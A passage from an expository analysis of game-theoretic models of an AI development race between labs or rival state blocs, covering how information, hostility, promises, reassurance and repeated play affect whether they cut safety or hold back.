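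Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, in which more teams can make the race safer. This can happen when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. With h at 0.5 and μ at 5, their formula gives a risk of 3 percent for two teams and about 1.3 percent for five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut corners in this case, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

In later models of competing firms, the number of competitors also affects safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) holds the industry's total resources fixed and divides them among more firms. The firms then spend more on speed and less on safety. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

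Gan (2026) argues in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that a lab that speeds up gets all of the improvement in its chance of winning but bears only part of the danger it adds. In Gan's illustrative calibration, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A rule binding all three labs on how much computing power goes into research would stretch this to 69 months. If only one lab adopted the slower pace, its rivals would only partly slow down, so the risk would fall much less than under the shared rule.

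### When information makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* claims that teams are safer if they know less. The table uses the paper's formulas to calculate the chance of disaster in four cases, under each assumption about what teams know.

| Teams | Hostility (h) | Spread of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
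| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Safety is never worse when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities than when they know more. A team will cut safety if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind, but without that information it has no special reason to.

Whether private or public knowledge is more dangerous varies from row to row. Under private knowledge, only a weak team takes large risks, and it wins only if all its rivals are weak too. Under public knowledge, the danger is high whenever the best two teams are close to each other, however strong they are. When μ is large, two teams are more likely to be close than to both be weak, so public knowledge is more dangerous in the first and third rows. It is safer in the last row, where μ and hostility are both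 low. The report's abstract says that danger increases the more teams know about each other, but its main text notes this exception.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found a larger exception by adding luck. In their model of two states, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, the better performer does not always win. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state i beats state j with probability

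exp(m kᵢ) / (exp(m kᵢ) + exp(m kⱼ)).

The number m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0, each side has a 50 percent chance of winning, whatever its performance. A lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 52 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 10 and 99 percent if m is 50. Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting safety then raises the chance of winning by more.

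In this model, publishing capabilities leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut safety sharply if they learn they are close. Which effect is larger depends on m. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with μ at 1.44 and hostility at 0.9, publishing is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above it. When m is about 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives about a 65 percent chance of winning.

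Secrecy may not help much even in a decisive race. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues cover the limiting case where the better performer always wins. With the same μ and hostility, they give a risk of about 49 percent whether capabilities are private or public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the United States would give up the competition. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rapidly built more missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The paper argues that credible disclosure might have prevented that race. In the space race, information about a rival's progress had the opposite effect. The launch of Sputnik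 in October 1957 revealed that the Soviet Union was a close rival, and the United States, which had not treated its own satellite programme as urgent, launched a satellite four months later.

The examples illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence for it. The missile case shows how fast the United States built weapons, but the model is about how much accident risk a state accepts to build them faster. The history of the atomic bomb is more relevant. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government spent heavily on the project. It went ahead with the first test in 1945 although the physicist Edward Teller and others still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

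The finding about information is not an argument against letting rivals inspect each other's work. It comes from one-shot games, in which a state learns where its rival stands but cannot respond to what the rival does next. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a continuing race, where hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that learning sooner that a rival has stopped can also do harm, since each firm may wait for the other to stop first.

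Sharing technology has a different effect from disclosing who is ahead. Gan calculates that if every lab published its capability findings at once, the labs would slow to the pace they would choose if they decided jointly. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, being level with a rival is dangerous because a lab can pull ahead by cutting safety slightly, but in Gan's ideal case no lab can pull ahead, however fast it works. In practice, though, labs release findings late and keep some private.

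### When the loser can cause a disaster too

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. Both states take less care as the loser's safety counts for more, because each gives up speed for its own precautions but controls only part of the danger. When hostility is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability, weighting the winner's and loser's safety equally cuts each state's safety to 55 percent of what it would be if only the winner's counted, provided that level is below the maximum.

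This differs from the earlier result, in which a bloc has more reason to stay out if a second racer adds to the danger, because the two models treat the second racer differently. In the weighted average, the loser's danger replaces part of the winner's. In the earlier example, the second racer's danger was added to the first's, so a bloc could prevent all of that added danger by not racing.

### A leader and a laggard that can race or pause

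*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) returns to two strategies but keeps the capability lead. A leading state and a trailing one each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. Safety, s, is 1 (complete) for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so if a racer wins there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe.

A safe victory is worth 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and lies between 0 and 1. Both states get −C in a catastrophe. If q is state i's chance of winning, its expected payoff is

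q[sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + (1 − q)[sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C].

The term in the first bracket is what a bloc can expect if it wins, and the term in the second is what it can expect if its rival wins.

When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with a base probability of 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ measures how much luck decides who comes first. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formula the two states' chances always add up to 1, so one of them always builds it. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, m is the inverse of σ, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to an m of 10.

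A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(B), where B = (1 − s)/σ. If s is 0.85 and σ is 0.1, B is 1.5 and the odds are multiplied by about 4.5. If the two states are evenly matched, racing while the other pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

Roussel and colleagues derive four thresholds for C, two for each state. They follow a single pattern if r stands for the rival's base chance of winning. A state does at least as well by pausing as by racing if:

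- its rival pauses and C ≥ rW(1 − exp(−B))/(1 − s) − 1
- its rival races and C ≥ rsW(exp(B) − 1)/(1 − s) − 1

For the leader, r is the laggard's base chance, which is small. For the laggard, r is the leader's base chance, which is large, so the laggard needs a greater fear of catastrophe before it will pause. With W at 1, the thresholds come to about 5.18r − 1 and 19.73r − 1:

| Leader's base chance | Leader pauses if laggard pauses | Laggard pauses if leader pauses | Leader pauses if laggard races | Laggard pauses if leader races |
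|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C above 1.6 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 70% | C above 0.6 | C above 2.6 | C above 4.9 | C above 12.8 |
| 90% | always | C above 3.7 | C above 1.0 | C above 16.8 |

These thresholds produce four situations. In *harmony*, the only equilibrium is for both to pause. In *trust*, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. In *preemption*, the only equilibrium is for both to race. In *subversion*, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

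When states are evenly matched, preemption lasts until a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good (C ≈ 1.6). When C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a situation of trust. Above about 8.9, mutual pausing is the only equilibrium.

In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, racing remains an equilibrium however great the danger, because a state that pauses alone leaves the danger unchanged. Here, an evenly matched state that pauses alone still has an 18 percent chance of winning, and there is no catastrophe if it wins. Its pause therefore lowers the overall chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12.3 percent. Once C passes 8.9, that 2.7-point reduction is worth more to the state than the better odds of winning it would get by racing.

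### Why the laggard gambles

Suppose the leader has a 90 percent base chance of winning and C is 2. The payoffs are as follows, with the leader's first.

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.900, 0.100 | 0.568, 0.183 |
| **Leader races** | 0.537, −0.269 | 0.465, −0.215 |

The leader does better by pausing, regardless of what the laggard does, because it would probably win anyway and racing adds a great deal of danger and little to its chance of winning. The laggard does better by racing, whether or not the leader pauses. If the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent. In equilibrium, then, the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome called subversion.

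This is a rare case in which the leader does better by pausing even if the laggard races. The leader's chance of winning falls to 67 percent, but the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent instead of the 15 percent if both raced. The leader would still much prefer that the laggard paused too. According to the threshold formula, the laggard would do so if W fell from 1 to 0.64 or less, so that losing safely was worth at least 0.36 to it. Bova and colleagues find a similar effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a winner's commitment to give away part of the prize lowers the effective hostility.

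*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which states can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. In the model, a trailing state that is weak, or only moderately hostile to its rival, avoids risky deployment unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of that work as finding that a larger gap makes the race safer when enmity is low and more dangerous when it is high. People also seem to react to falling behind. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who trailed chose unsafe development more often.

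With σ at 0.1 and W at 1, Roussel and colleagues' own thresholds conflict with their claim that preemption dominates when the states are nearly level. With C at 2, evenly matched states could sustain a mutual pause. Once the leader's base chance passes 58 percent, the laggard will no longer pause, and both states race. The leader feels safe enough to pause alone only when its base chance passes 85 percent. Preemption covers the widest range of C, lasting until C reaches 3.1, when the leader's base chance is about 79 percent. The lead is then about as large as the advantage from racing, so the laggard can draw roughly level by racing while the leader pauses.

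A lead is fixed in all these one-shot models, but in a longer race the leader can choose to give it up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, one of two firms can pause until safety research or its rival catches up. Whether pausing benefits the leader depends on what the rival does after catching up. In one example, a leader that starts level with the safety threshold gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it slows down until its rival draws level and then races again, slightly less than the 0.3448 it gets by racing at once. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, the leader prefers to let it catch up. But if capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing, because waiting would take too long and existing systems would remain dangerous in the meantime.

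### How much depends on the assumptions

Roussel and colleagues assume the 15 percent risk, basing it on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes such as extinction. Respondents were judging the future of AI as a whole, so their estimates do not support the model's assignment of all the risk to racing and none to a pause.

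The figure also does two jobs in the formulas. It determines both how dangerous a racer is and how much speed it gains, so changing it moves the thresholds for evenly matched states in opposite directions:

| Risk if a racer wins | Mutual pausing becomes an equilibrium | Mutual racing stops being an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | C = 2.9 | C = 5.2 |
| 15% | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
| 30% | C = 0.6 | C = 21.3 |

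More dangerous racing makes a mutual pause easier to keep. It also makes a mutual race harder to leave, because the added danger comes with added speed, and a state that stops alone falls further behind. If the speed advantage stayed at its original level, the race would not become harder to leave. Raising the risk from 15 to 30 percent would then lower the threshold in the last column from 8.9 to 3.1.

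A bigger weakness is the all-or-nothing choice of safety level. Roussel and colleagues attribute their findings of trust and subversion, which are missing from Armstrong and colleagues' model, to allowing only two levels of safety and letting a catastrophe be worse than losing the race. But Armstrong and colleagues already make the second assumption whenever hostility, h, is below 1. The payoffs of the two models match if h = W/(1 + C), so W = 1 and C = 2 give a hostility of one-third. The two equilibria between evenly matched states come from the restriction to two levels.

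A state can gain by breaking a mutual pause with a small cut in safety, even when it would lose by racing fully. When the states are evenly matched and C is 2, a state that races while its rival pauses gets 0.45, less than the 0.50 from a mutual pause. But if it could lower its safety from 1 to 0.95, it would get 0.53, because its chance of winning would rise to 62 percent and its AI would be only slightly more dangerous.

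The rival has the same temptation, and neither has a reason to stop at 0.95. When the states are level, each percentage point of safety given up adds 2.5 points to a state's chance of winning. The gain from cutting a little further equals the added danger when s = (1 + C)/5. With C at 2, both would settle at 0.6, with a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, far more than in the model's outright race. Complete safety on both sides would be stable only if C were at least 4, compared with 1.6 before.

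Roussel and colleagues argue that the two-way choice is closer to how governments decide. That is plausible for a public ban on a type of system, but less so for a promise to develop it carefully. They also suggest adding a third option, in which a state continues development with more attention to safety.

The last assumption is that a mutual pause, which Roussel and colleagues call a moratorium, still ends with one state winning safely. In their model, a state that pauses alone may also win. Both outcomes are reasonable for a temporary halt that gives safety research time to finish, but not for an agreement that nobody should build superintelligence.

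Suppose instead that a state that pauses cannot win, and that each state values a world without superintelligence at v. A state that breaks a mutual halt is then sure to win the race, and its expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.15C. If v is 0.5, which is what each evenly matched state expects from a mutual pause in the original model, breaking the halt is the better choice until C reaches about 2.3. If v is 0, the same as losing the race, it is the better choice until C reaches about 5.7. A halt would therefore be easier to keep among states that are content with the world as it is.

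The racing equilibrium changes more. If both states race, each gets 0.425 − 0.15C, while a state that stops alone gets −0.15C. Stopping alone therefore lowers a state's payoff by 0.425 however bad a catastrophe would be, so the threshold at 8.9 disappears. The same is true in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, where a pause also means not building.

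## Why shared knowledge does not end the race

Suppose the governments of both blocs accept every number in the running example. They then agree that both would be better off if neither raced. This agreement gives neither a reason to stop, because each government controls only its own choice, and racing is its best reply whatever the other does.

Better knowledge may even make a bloc less hopeful. A bloc that does not know its rival's payoffs can imagine that the rival prefers to hold back. Once it learns them, it can work out that the rival will race.

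Promises do little to help. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) had students in Barcelona play a prisoner's dilemma for money. One player in each pair first sent a written message stating their intended move. Senders promised to cooperate 79 percent of the time but kept about one promise in ten.

Knowledge can help if it changes the payoffs. If new evidence convinced both governments that the danger, c, was 25 rather than 10, they would be in a stag hunt, where neither would want to break mutual restraint. Evidence about the danger of a race can therefore help more than proof that the race is a trap. But it may not be enough, because a bloc in a stag hunt still races if it expects its rival to. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the two countries would also need ways to share information and check each other's promises.

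### Could similar blocs reason their way out?

One objection is that two blocs that reason alike will reach the same decision, so either both will race or both will hold back. Since mutual restraint is better for both, each should hold back. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality" in 1983.

The argument can hold even if the blocs are not identical. Let m be the probability that a bloc's rival makes the same choice it does. In the running example, holding back is worth 60m + 34(1 − m), and racing is worth 50m + 66(1 − m). Holding back is worth more if m is above about 76 percent.

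Most game theorists reject this calculation because it treats a bloc's choice as if it could change the rival's. The rival will either race or hold back, and the bloc does better by racing in either case. Two governments may well act alike because they share fears, but if one of them held back, the other would still have those fears.

Some philosophers reply that a rational player should care about what its choice is evidence for, as well as what it causes. Their case is strongest for two copies of one computer program, where the same procedure makes both choices. The governments in Washington and Beijing have different leaders, institutions and information. To hold back because of this argument, either government would have to be at least 76 percent sure that the other would follow the argument too. The two governments have often acted alike, but this is weak evidence that they would do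 so here, since rivals also act alike when they are reacting to each other.

Similarity between governments is more useful in a stag hunt. A government that would hold back if it trusted its rival can reasonably guess that a similar government would too, without supposing that its own choice affects the other's. How much this helps depends on how confident each government must be in the other's restraint before it holds back.

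### How sure a bloc has to be

Let p be the probability, in a bloc's own judgement, that its rival will hold back. Restraint is then worth pR + (1 − p)S to the bloc, and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Subtracting the second from the first gives

p(R − T) − (1 − p)(P − S) = p(c − k) − (1 − p)k = pc − k.

Restraint is the better choice for a bloc if its confidence that its rival will hold back is above p* = k/c. With k at 16 and c at 25, that threshold is 64 percent. A bloc that is only 60 percent sure can expect a payoff of 43.6 from restraint and 44.6 from racing. Two blocs could therefore both race even though each prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome and thinks its rival is more likely than not to hold back.

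The same formula covers the prisoner's dilemma. With c at 10, p* is 1.6, and no bloc can be 160 percent sure of anything.

For other stag hunts, p* is the loss from stopping alone divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from breaking restraint. This formula gives very different values of p* for the models already described.

| Stag hunt | Loss from stopping alone (P − S) | Loss from breaking restraint (R − T) | Confidence needed |
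|---|---|---|---|
| Roussel and colleagues, states level, C = 2 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 79% |
| Abraham and colleagues, c = 25 | 16 | 9 | 64% |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, 20% chance of catastrophe | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, last step | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 1 | 8 | 11% |

Stag hunts differ in how much trust a government needs before it holds back, so it matters a good deal which one the blocs are in. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of their payoffs should matter. The order is enough to identify the game, but the trust needed also depends on the sizes of the payoffs. If holding back alone were worth −9 in their last step instead of 0, the order would be the same, but a government would need to be 83 percent confident that the other side will hold back, up from 33 percent.

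### Which choice is the safer bet

In 1988 the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a way to compare two equilibria by their riskiness. For each equilibrium, they multiplied together what each player would lose by being the only one to leave it, and they called the equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominant. With c at 25, the product is 16 × 16 = 256 for mutual racing and 9 × 9 = 81 for mutual restraint, so racing is risk-dominant even though restraint gives both blocs a higher payoff.

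A simpler test applies when two players have the same payoffs. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the risk-dominant choice as roughly the best reply for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either option. Restraint passes this test only if p* is below one half, which means c must exceed 2k. If k is 16, the danger c must be above 32.

This leaves a wide range of c, from 16 to 32, in which mutual restraint is stable and better for both blocs but racing is the safer bet. Making the race more dangerous reduces the problem, but even at c = 64 a bloc must be 25 percent sure that its rival will hold back. Danger added by a second racer favors restraint more strongly because it reduces what a bloc loses by stopping alone. If the first racer creates a danger of 25 and a second would add 8, the confidence a bloc needs in its rival's restraint falls from 64 to 47 percent,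 and restraint becomes the safer bet.

### Knowing that the other side knows

A bloc can't work out how likely its rival is to hold back by studying AI alone. The rival also needs to be 64 percent sure that the first bloc will hold back, so its choice depends on what it thinks the first bloc expects it to do.

Suppose each government privately concludes that c is 25. Both now know they are in a stag hunt. But if Washington thinks Beijing still puts c at 10, it expects Beijing to race, so it races too. Beijing may be making the same mistake about Washington. A fact is common knowledge only if both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

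In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed how much can depend on the later steps. In his electronic mail game, two players exchange automatic messages about which game they are in. In a version with the payoffs above, the danger is equally likely to be low (c = 10) or high (c = 25), and only Bloc 1 finds out which. If it is high, Bloc 1's computer sends a message to Bloc 2's computer. Each computer then confirms every message it receives, until one fails to arrive. Each message has a 10 percent chance of failing.

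1. If the danger is low, Bloc 1 races, because racing is dominant.
2. Suppose Bloc 2 has received nothing. Either the danger is low (probability 0.5) or it is high and the first message failed (0.05). Bloc 2 is therefore 91 percent sure that the danger is low and Bloc 1 is racing, so it races.
3. Suppose Bloc 1 knows that the danger is high but has received no confirmation. Either its message failed (10 percent) or Bloc 2's confirmation did (9 percent). The first is slightly more likely, and in that case Bloc 2 races. Bloc 1 can be at most 47 percent sure that Bloc 2 will hold back. It needs 64 percent, so it races.
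4. Suppose Bloc 2 has received the first message and confirmed it, but has heard nothing since. Its confirmation is slightly more likely to have failed than the reply to it. If the confirmation failed, Bloc 1 is in the position described in step 3 and races. So Bloc 2 races as well.

The same reasoning applies after every later message. Both governments still race even if ten confirmations get through and each knows a great deal about what the other knows.

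Rubinstein doubted that real people would behave like this after a long exchange, and people seldom reason through so many steps. The result also depends on racing being the safer choice. If high danger meant a c of 40, a bloc would need only 40 percent confidence to hold back, so the 47 percent in step 3 would be enough. The blocs could then hold back as soon as Bloc 1 had sent its first message.

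Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, found that coordination still fails with more realistic timing, and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. But *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* shows that a mediator can solve the problem by informing both players in the same way. Suppose a mediator learned that the danger was high and sent each bloc a separate message, again with a 10 percent chance of failing. A bloc that received its message would be 90 percent sure that the other had received one too, well above the 64 percent it needs. Common knowledge would make coordination easier, but blocs can coordinate without it if each has good enough reason to expect the other to act.

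### How small doubts spread

The two sides may also read the same evidence slightly differently. In a global game, the payoffs are random and each player observes them with a small error. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) proved that in games with two players and two choices, rational players must make the risk-dominant choice as the error approaches zero.

Suppose k is still 16 and each bloc's estimate of c can be off by up to 1 in either direction. A bloc whose estimate is below 16 races because it thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma. A bloc with an estimate of 16.5 thinks it is in a stag hunt, but there is a 28 percent chance that its rival's estimate is below 16. It would need to be 97 percent sure that its rival won't race, so it races too. That gives a bloc with a slightly higher estimate reason to race, and the same reasoning then applies to still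 higher estimates.

At each stage, a bloc whose estimate is just above the highest one known to lead to racing thinks there is almost a 50 percent chance that its rival's estimate is lower than its own. So it can't be much more than 50 percent sure that its rival will hold back, and it races unless k/c is below about one half. The process stops only when c reaches about 32. Two blocs that both estimate the danger at 25 will race, although each is certain that the danger is at least 24 and that its rival's estimate is at least 23.

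Small errors rule out restraint when c is below about 32, but they do not guarantee it when c is higher. The full result of van Damme and Carlsson does not follow from the payoffs of Abraham and colleagues above 32, because the proof needs some possible games in which restraint is dominant. Confidence can then spread down from those games as doubt spreads up. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, more danger never makes restraint dominant, because a bloc loses k by stopping alone however large c is.

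Doubt about the rival's motives can have the same effect. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, study two governments deciding whether to build a new weapon. Each knows its own cost of building but not the other's, and almost every government would rather that neither built. A few have such low costs that they would build whatever the other did. If p is the probability that the rival builds, a government builds when its cost is below

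(1 − p)μ + pd,

where μ is the benefit of being the only one with the weapon and d is the harm from being the only one without it.

Suppose d is 10, μ is 0.09, and the cost of building is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 9. Only 1 percent of governments would build regardless of what the other side does. But a 1 percent chance of facing such a government makes building worthwhile for 2.1 percent of governments, a 2.1 percent chance makes it worthwhile for 3.3 percent, and after about 25 rounds of this reasoning every government builds. In an AI race, the governments that start the process could be those that consider the danger negligible. Neither side has to be such a government, as long as neither can rule out that the other is.

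This result requires wide uncertainty about the rival. If governments with low costs are rare enough, the process stops early. Baliga and Sjöström also show that the process can't take hold if one government's preferences are common knowledge, so one transparent bloc could help prevent it even if the other remained opaque.

### What a promise is worth

The blocs could talk and try to reach an agreement. Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it does not lower the sender's payoff or bind the sender. In 1990 Robert Aumann argued that cheap talk may be useless even when keeping the agreement would be an equilibrium.

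With c at 25, a bloc that intends to race gets 51 if its rival holds back and 35 if its rival races, so it wants the rival to believe that it will hold back. A bloc that intends to hold back wants the rival to believe this too, since it gets 60 if its rival also holds back and 19 if its rival races. Both kinds of bloc will therefore make the same promise, and the rival can't tell from it which kind it faces. Charness quotes Aumann as saying that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

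Charness reports that the economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would work anyway. A bloc that expects its rival to believe it does best by keeping its promise, because its payoff is then 60 rather than 51. Farrell also thought that the order might matter. He found Aumann's argument compelling if a player decides what to do before speaking, but thought the case was less clear if the player speaks first and decides afterwards.

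Talking helped players reach the better equilibrium in an experiment, but much less when they could gain by misleading each other. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested two stag hunts on 160 people in Manchester, half of whom told each other their intentions before choosing. In the first game, a player who meant to play safe earned the same whatever the other did, so had no reason to mislead. Talking raised the share of pairs that reached the better equilibrium from 2 to 70 percent. In the second game, as in an AI race, a player who meant to play safe still gained if the other took the risk. Talking raised the share only from 5.5 to 18.5 percent, and when both players had promised to cooperate, they kept fewer than half of their promises.

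Charness got a much better result in Barcelona, in games with the same incentive to mislead. When one player sent a message before either chose, 86 percent of pairs reached the better equilibrium, compared with 13 to 21 percent without messages. The amount of trust required does not explain the difference, because the second Manchester game and the hardest of the three Barcelona games both required 87.5 percent confidence, and 86 percent of pairs succeeded in that Barcelona game too. One possible reason is that only one player spoke in Barcelona, while both spoke at once in Manchester.

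Charness also tested Farrell's suggestion by making senders choose their moves before they wrote their messages, and talk then worked much less well. If governments are similar, a promise of restraint works better when a bloc makes it before settling on a plan to race.

Harsanyi drew a more pessimistic lesson from Aumann's argument. In their 1988 theory, he and Selten had given priority to the equilibrium with higher payoffs for everyone. By 1995, Aumann had persuaded him to rely on risk dominance alone.

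Baliga and Sjöström showed that cheap talk can carry information even though everyone wants the other side to disarm. In their model, each government can send a friendly message or a hostile one. Governments with high costs of building send the friendly message. The few that intend to build whatever happens also send it, because they want to catch the other side unarmed. Governments in between send the hostile message, because they most want to know what the other side will do. If both messages are hostile, both sides hold back, since each has shown that it isn't one of the few that always build. If one is hostile and the other friendly, both sides build.

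After two friendly messages, a government with high costs does not build, even though the other may be lying. It can accept that risk because the governments with in-between costs, which would have spread the fear, have identified themselves. If governments that always build are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

Talks between rivals are vulnerable to lying. In 1935 Hitler signed an agreement that limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the size of the British fleet, and Britain decided that trusting him was worth the risk. Baliga and Sjöström present this as a case of a government sending a friendly message while intending to arm anyway. They add that such talk is useless in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side already knows that the other will build.

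### Why states find it hard to trust each other

Unlike players in a laboratory, who have only one another's choices to worry about, a state also has to judge what its rival's preparations mean. Jervis (1978) explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain wanted a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. A bloc that develops AI to defend its computer networks may likewise gain the means to attack its rival's networks.

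Jervis compares this situation to a stag hunt and adds that a state's intentions can change. Even leaders who are content with the status quo can't bind their successors. So a bloc that is 90 percent sure it can trust its rival's present government may be much less sure about the one in power when the race is decided.

Sometimes planners do not consider mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did. It concluded that building was, on balance, the better choice, and never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

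According to Jervis, the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly. A state that could survive being cheated can risk waiting to see what its rival does. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, such a state has a smaller k. If k were 8 instead of 16, with c still at 25, a bloc would need to be only 32 percent sure of its rival.

A state can also try to earn trust by doing something it would not do if it meant to cheat. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed this idea, known as costly reassurance. As *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026) summarises it, states with peaceful aims can set themselves apart because they are willing to take greater risks for peace.

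The payoffs of Abraham and colleagues show how much such a signal would have to lower its sender's payoff. Suppose a rival will hold back if the signal convinces it and race if not. A bloc that intends to race anyway gains k, or 16, from being believed, however dangerous it thinks the race is. A bloc that will match its rival's restraint gains c, or 25, because mutual restraint replaces mutual racing. A signal that lowers the sender's payoff by 20 is therefore worth sending for the second bloc but not for the first. Any reduction between k and c would work, but in a prisoner's dilemma c is below k, so no such reduction exists.

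Gyarmathy and Lukyanov show that it can also matter whether a signal is public or private. In their model, successive generations of two groups meet, knowing only vaguely what happened last time. Private reassurance makes new conflicts less likely and does not prolong those that start. If signals sometimes leak, a public success can lead to lasting peace and a public failure to lasting distrust. They conclude that open pledges are better if the public can build on one success, and that private channels are safer otherwise.

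Advanced AI makes it harder for states to reassure each other. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It identifies two problems, which also affect a promise to slow development. First, a penalty for breaking a promise that looks large today may look trivial to a state that AI has made much richer and stronger. Second, a state's aims may change as its leaders change or as it gains power. Political embarrassment may also be too weak a deterrent, since it is unclear that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if doing so seemed to benefit the country.

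Patell and Guest still think reassurance could work, because a rival does not need complete confidence. It may doubt that AI can give anyone such an advantage, or expect to catch up later. A modest increase in trust could then keep it from attacking first. Likewise, a bloc at 60 percent could reach the 64 percent threshold with a small improvement.

### Promises that honest governments cannot make

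The race might continue even if the blocs fully knew each other's intentions. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when both would be better off with a settlement that spared them the cost of war. He found two main explanations. States may have private information about their strength and resolve and reasons to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to a settlement that both prefer. Better communication could help with the first problem, but the second can remain even when neither side has private information.

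An AI race could create a commitment problem if the advantage from racing grew over time. Suppose that today a bloc that holds back alone has a 30 percent chance of coming first. Then k is 16, which is below c at 25, so mutual restraint is stable. Later, AI systems become so useful for AI research that this chance falls to 10 percent. Now k is 0.4 × 80 = 32, which exceeds c, and the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma. Both governments may want restraint today, and each may know that the other does, but both can also see that each will have an incentive to abandon it later.

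The prospect can damage trust long before then. A bloc that expects to fall behind may prefer to act while it is still strong. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. In the example, each bloc would gain 32 − 25 = 7 by breaking restraint at the later stage, so a promise to hold back at that stage would be believable only if the penalty for breaking it were greater than 7.

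## Whether the threat of renewed racing can hold restraint in place

If a bloc breaks a promise of restraint, no court can punish it, but its rival can start racing again. A one-shot game leaves out this threat because each bloc chooses only once and neither can respond to the other's choice. The real competition goes on for years, so a bloc that cheats may later lose its rival's restraint.

### How a threat can replace trust

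Suppose two blocs play the running example repeatedly, with the same payoffs each round. Both follow the grim trigger rule, which is to hold back as long as both have always held back and to race forever after any breach. While both hold back, each gets 60 a round. If one bloc breaks the rule, it gets 66 in that round and 50 in every later round, so it gains 6 once and then loses 10 a round.

Whether that is a good bargain depends on how much the bloc cares about the future. The discount factor, δ, is the weight it gives to a payoff one round away, compared with the same payoff now. The later losses add up to 10δ/(1 − δ), which is at least 6 if δ is at least 0.375. In the standard letters, restraint holds if

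δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

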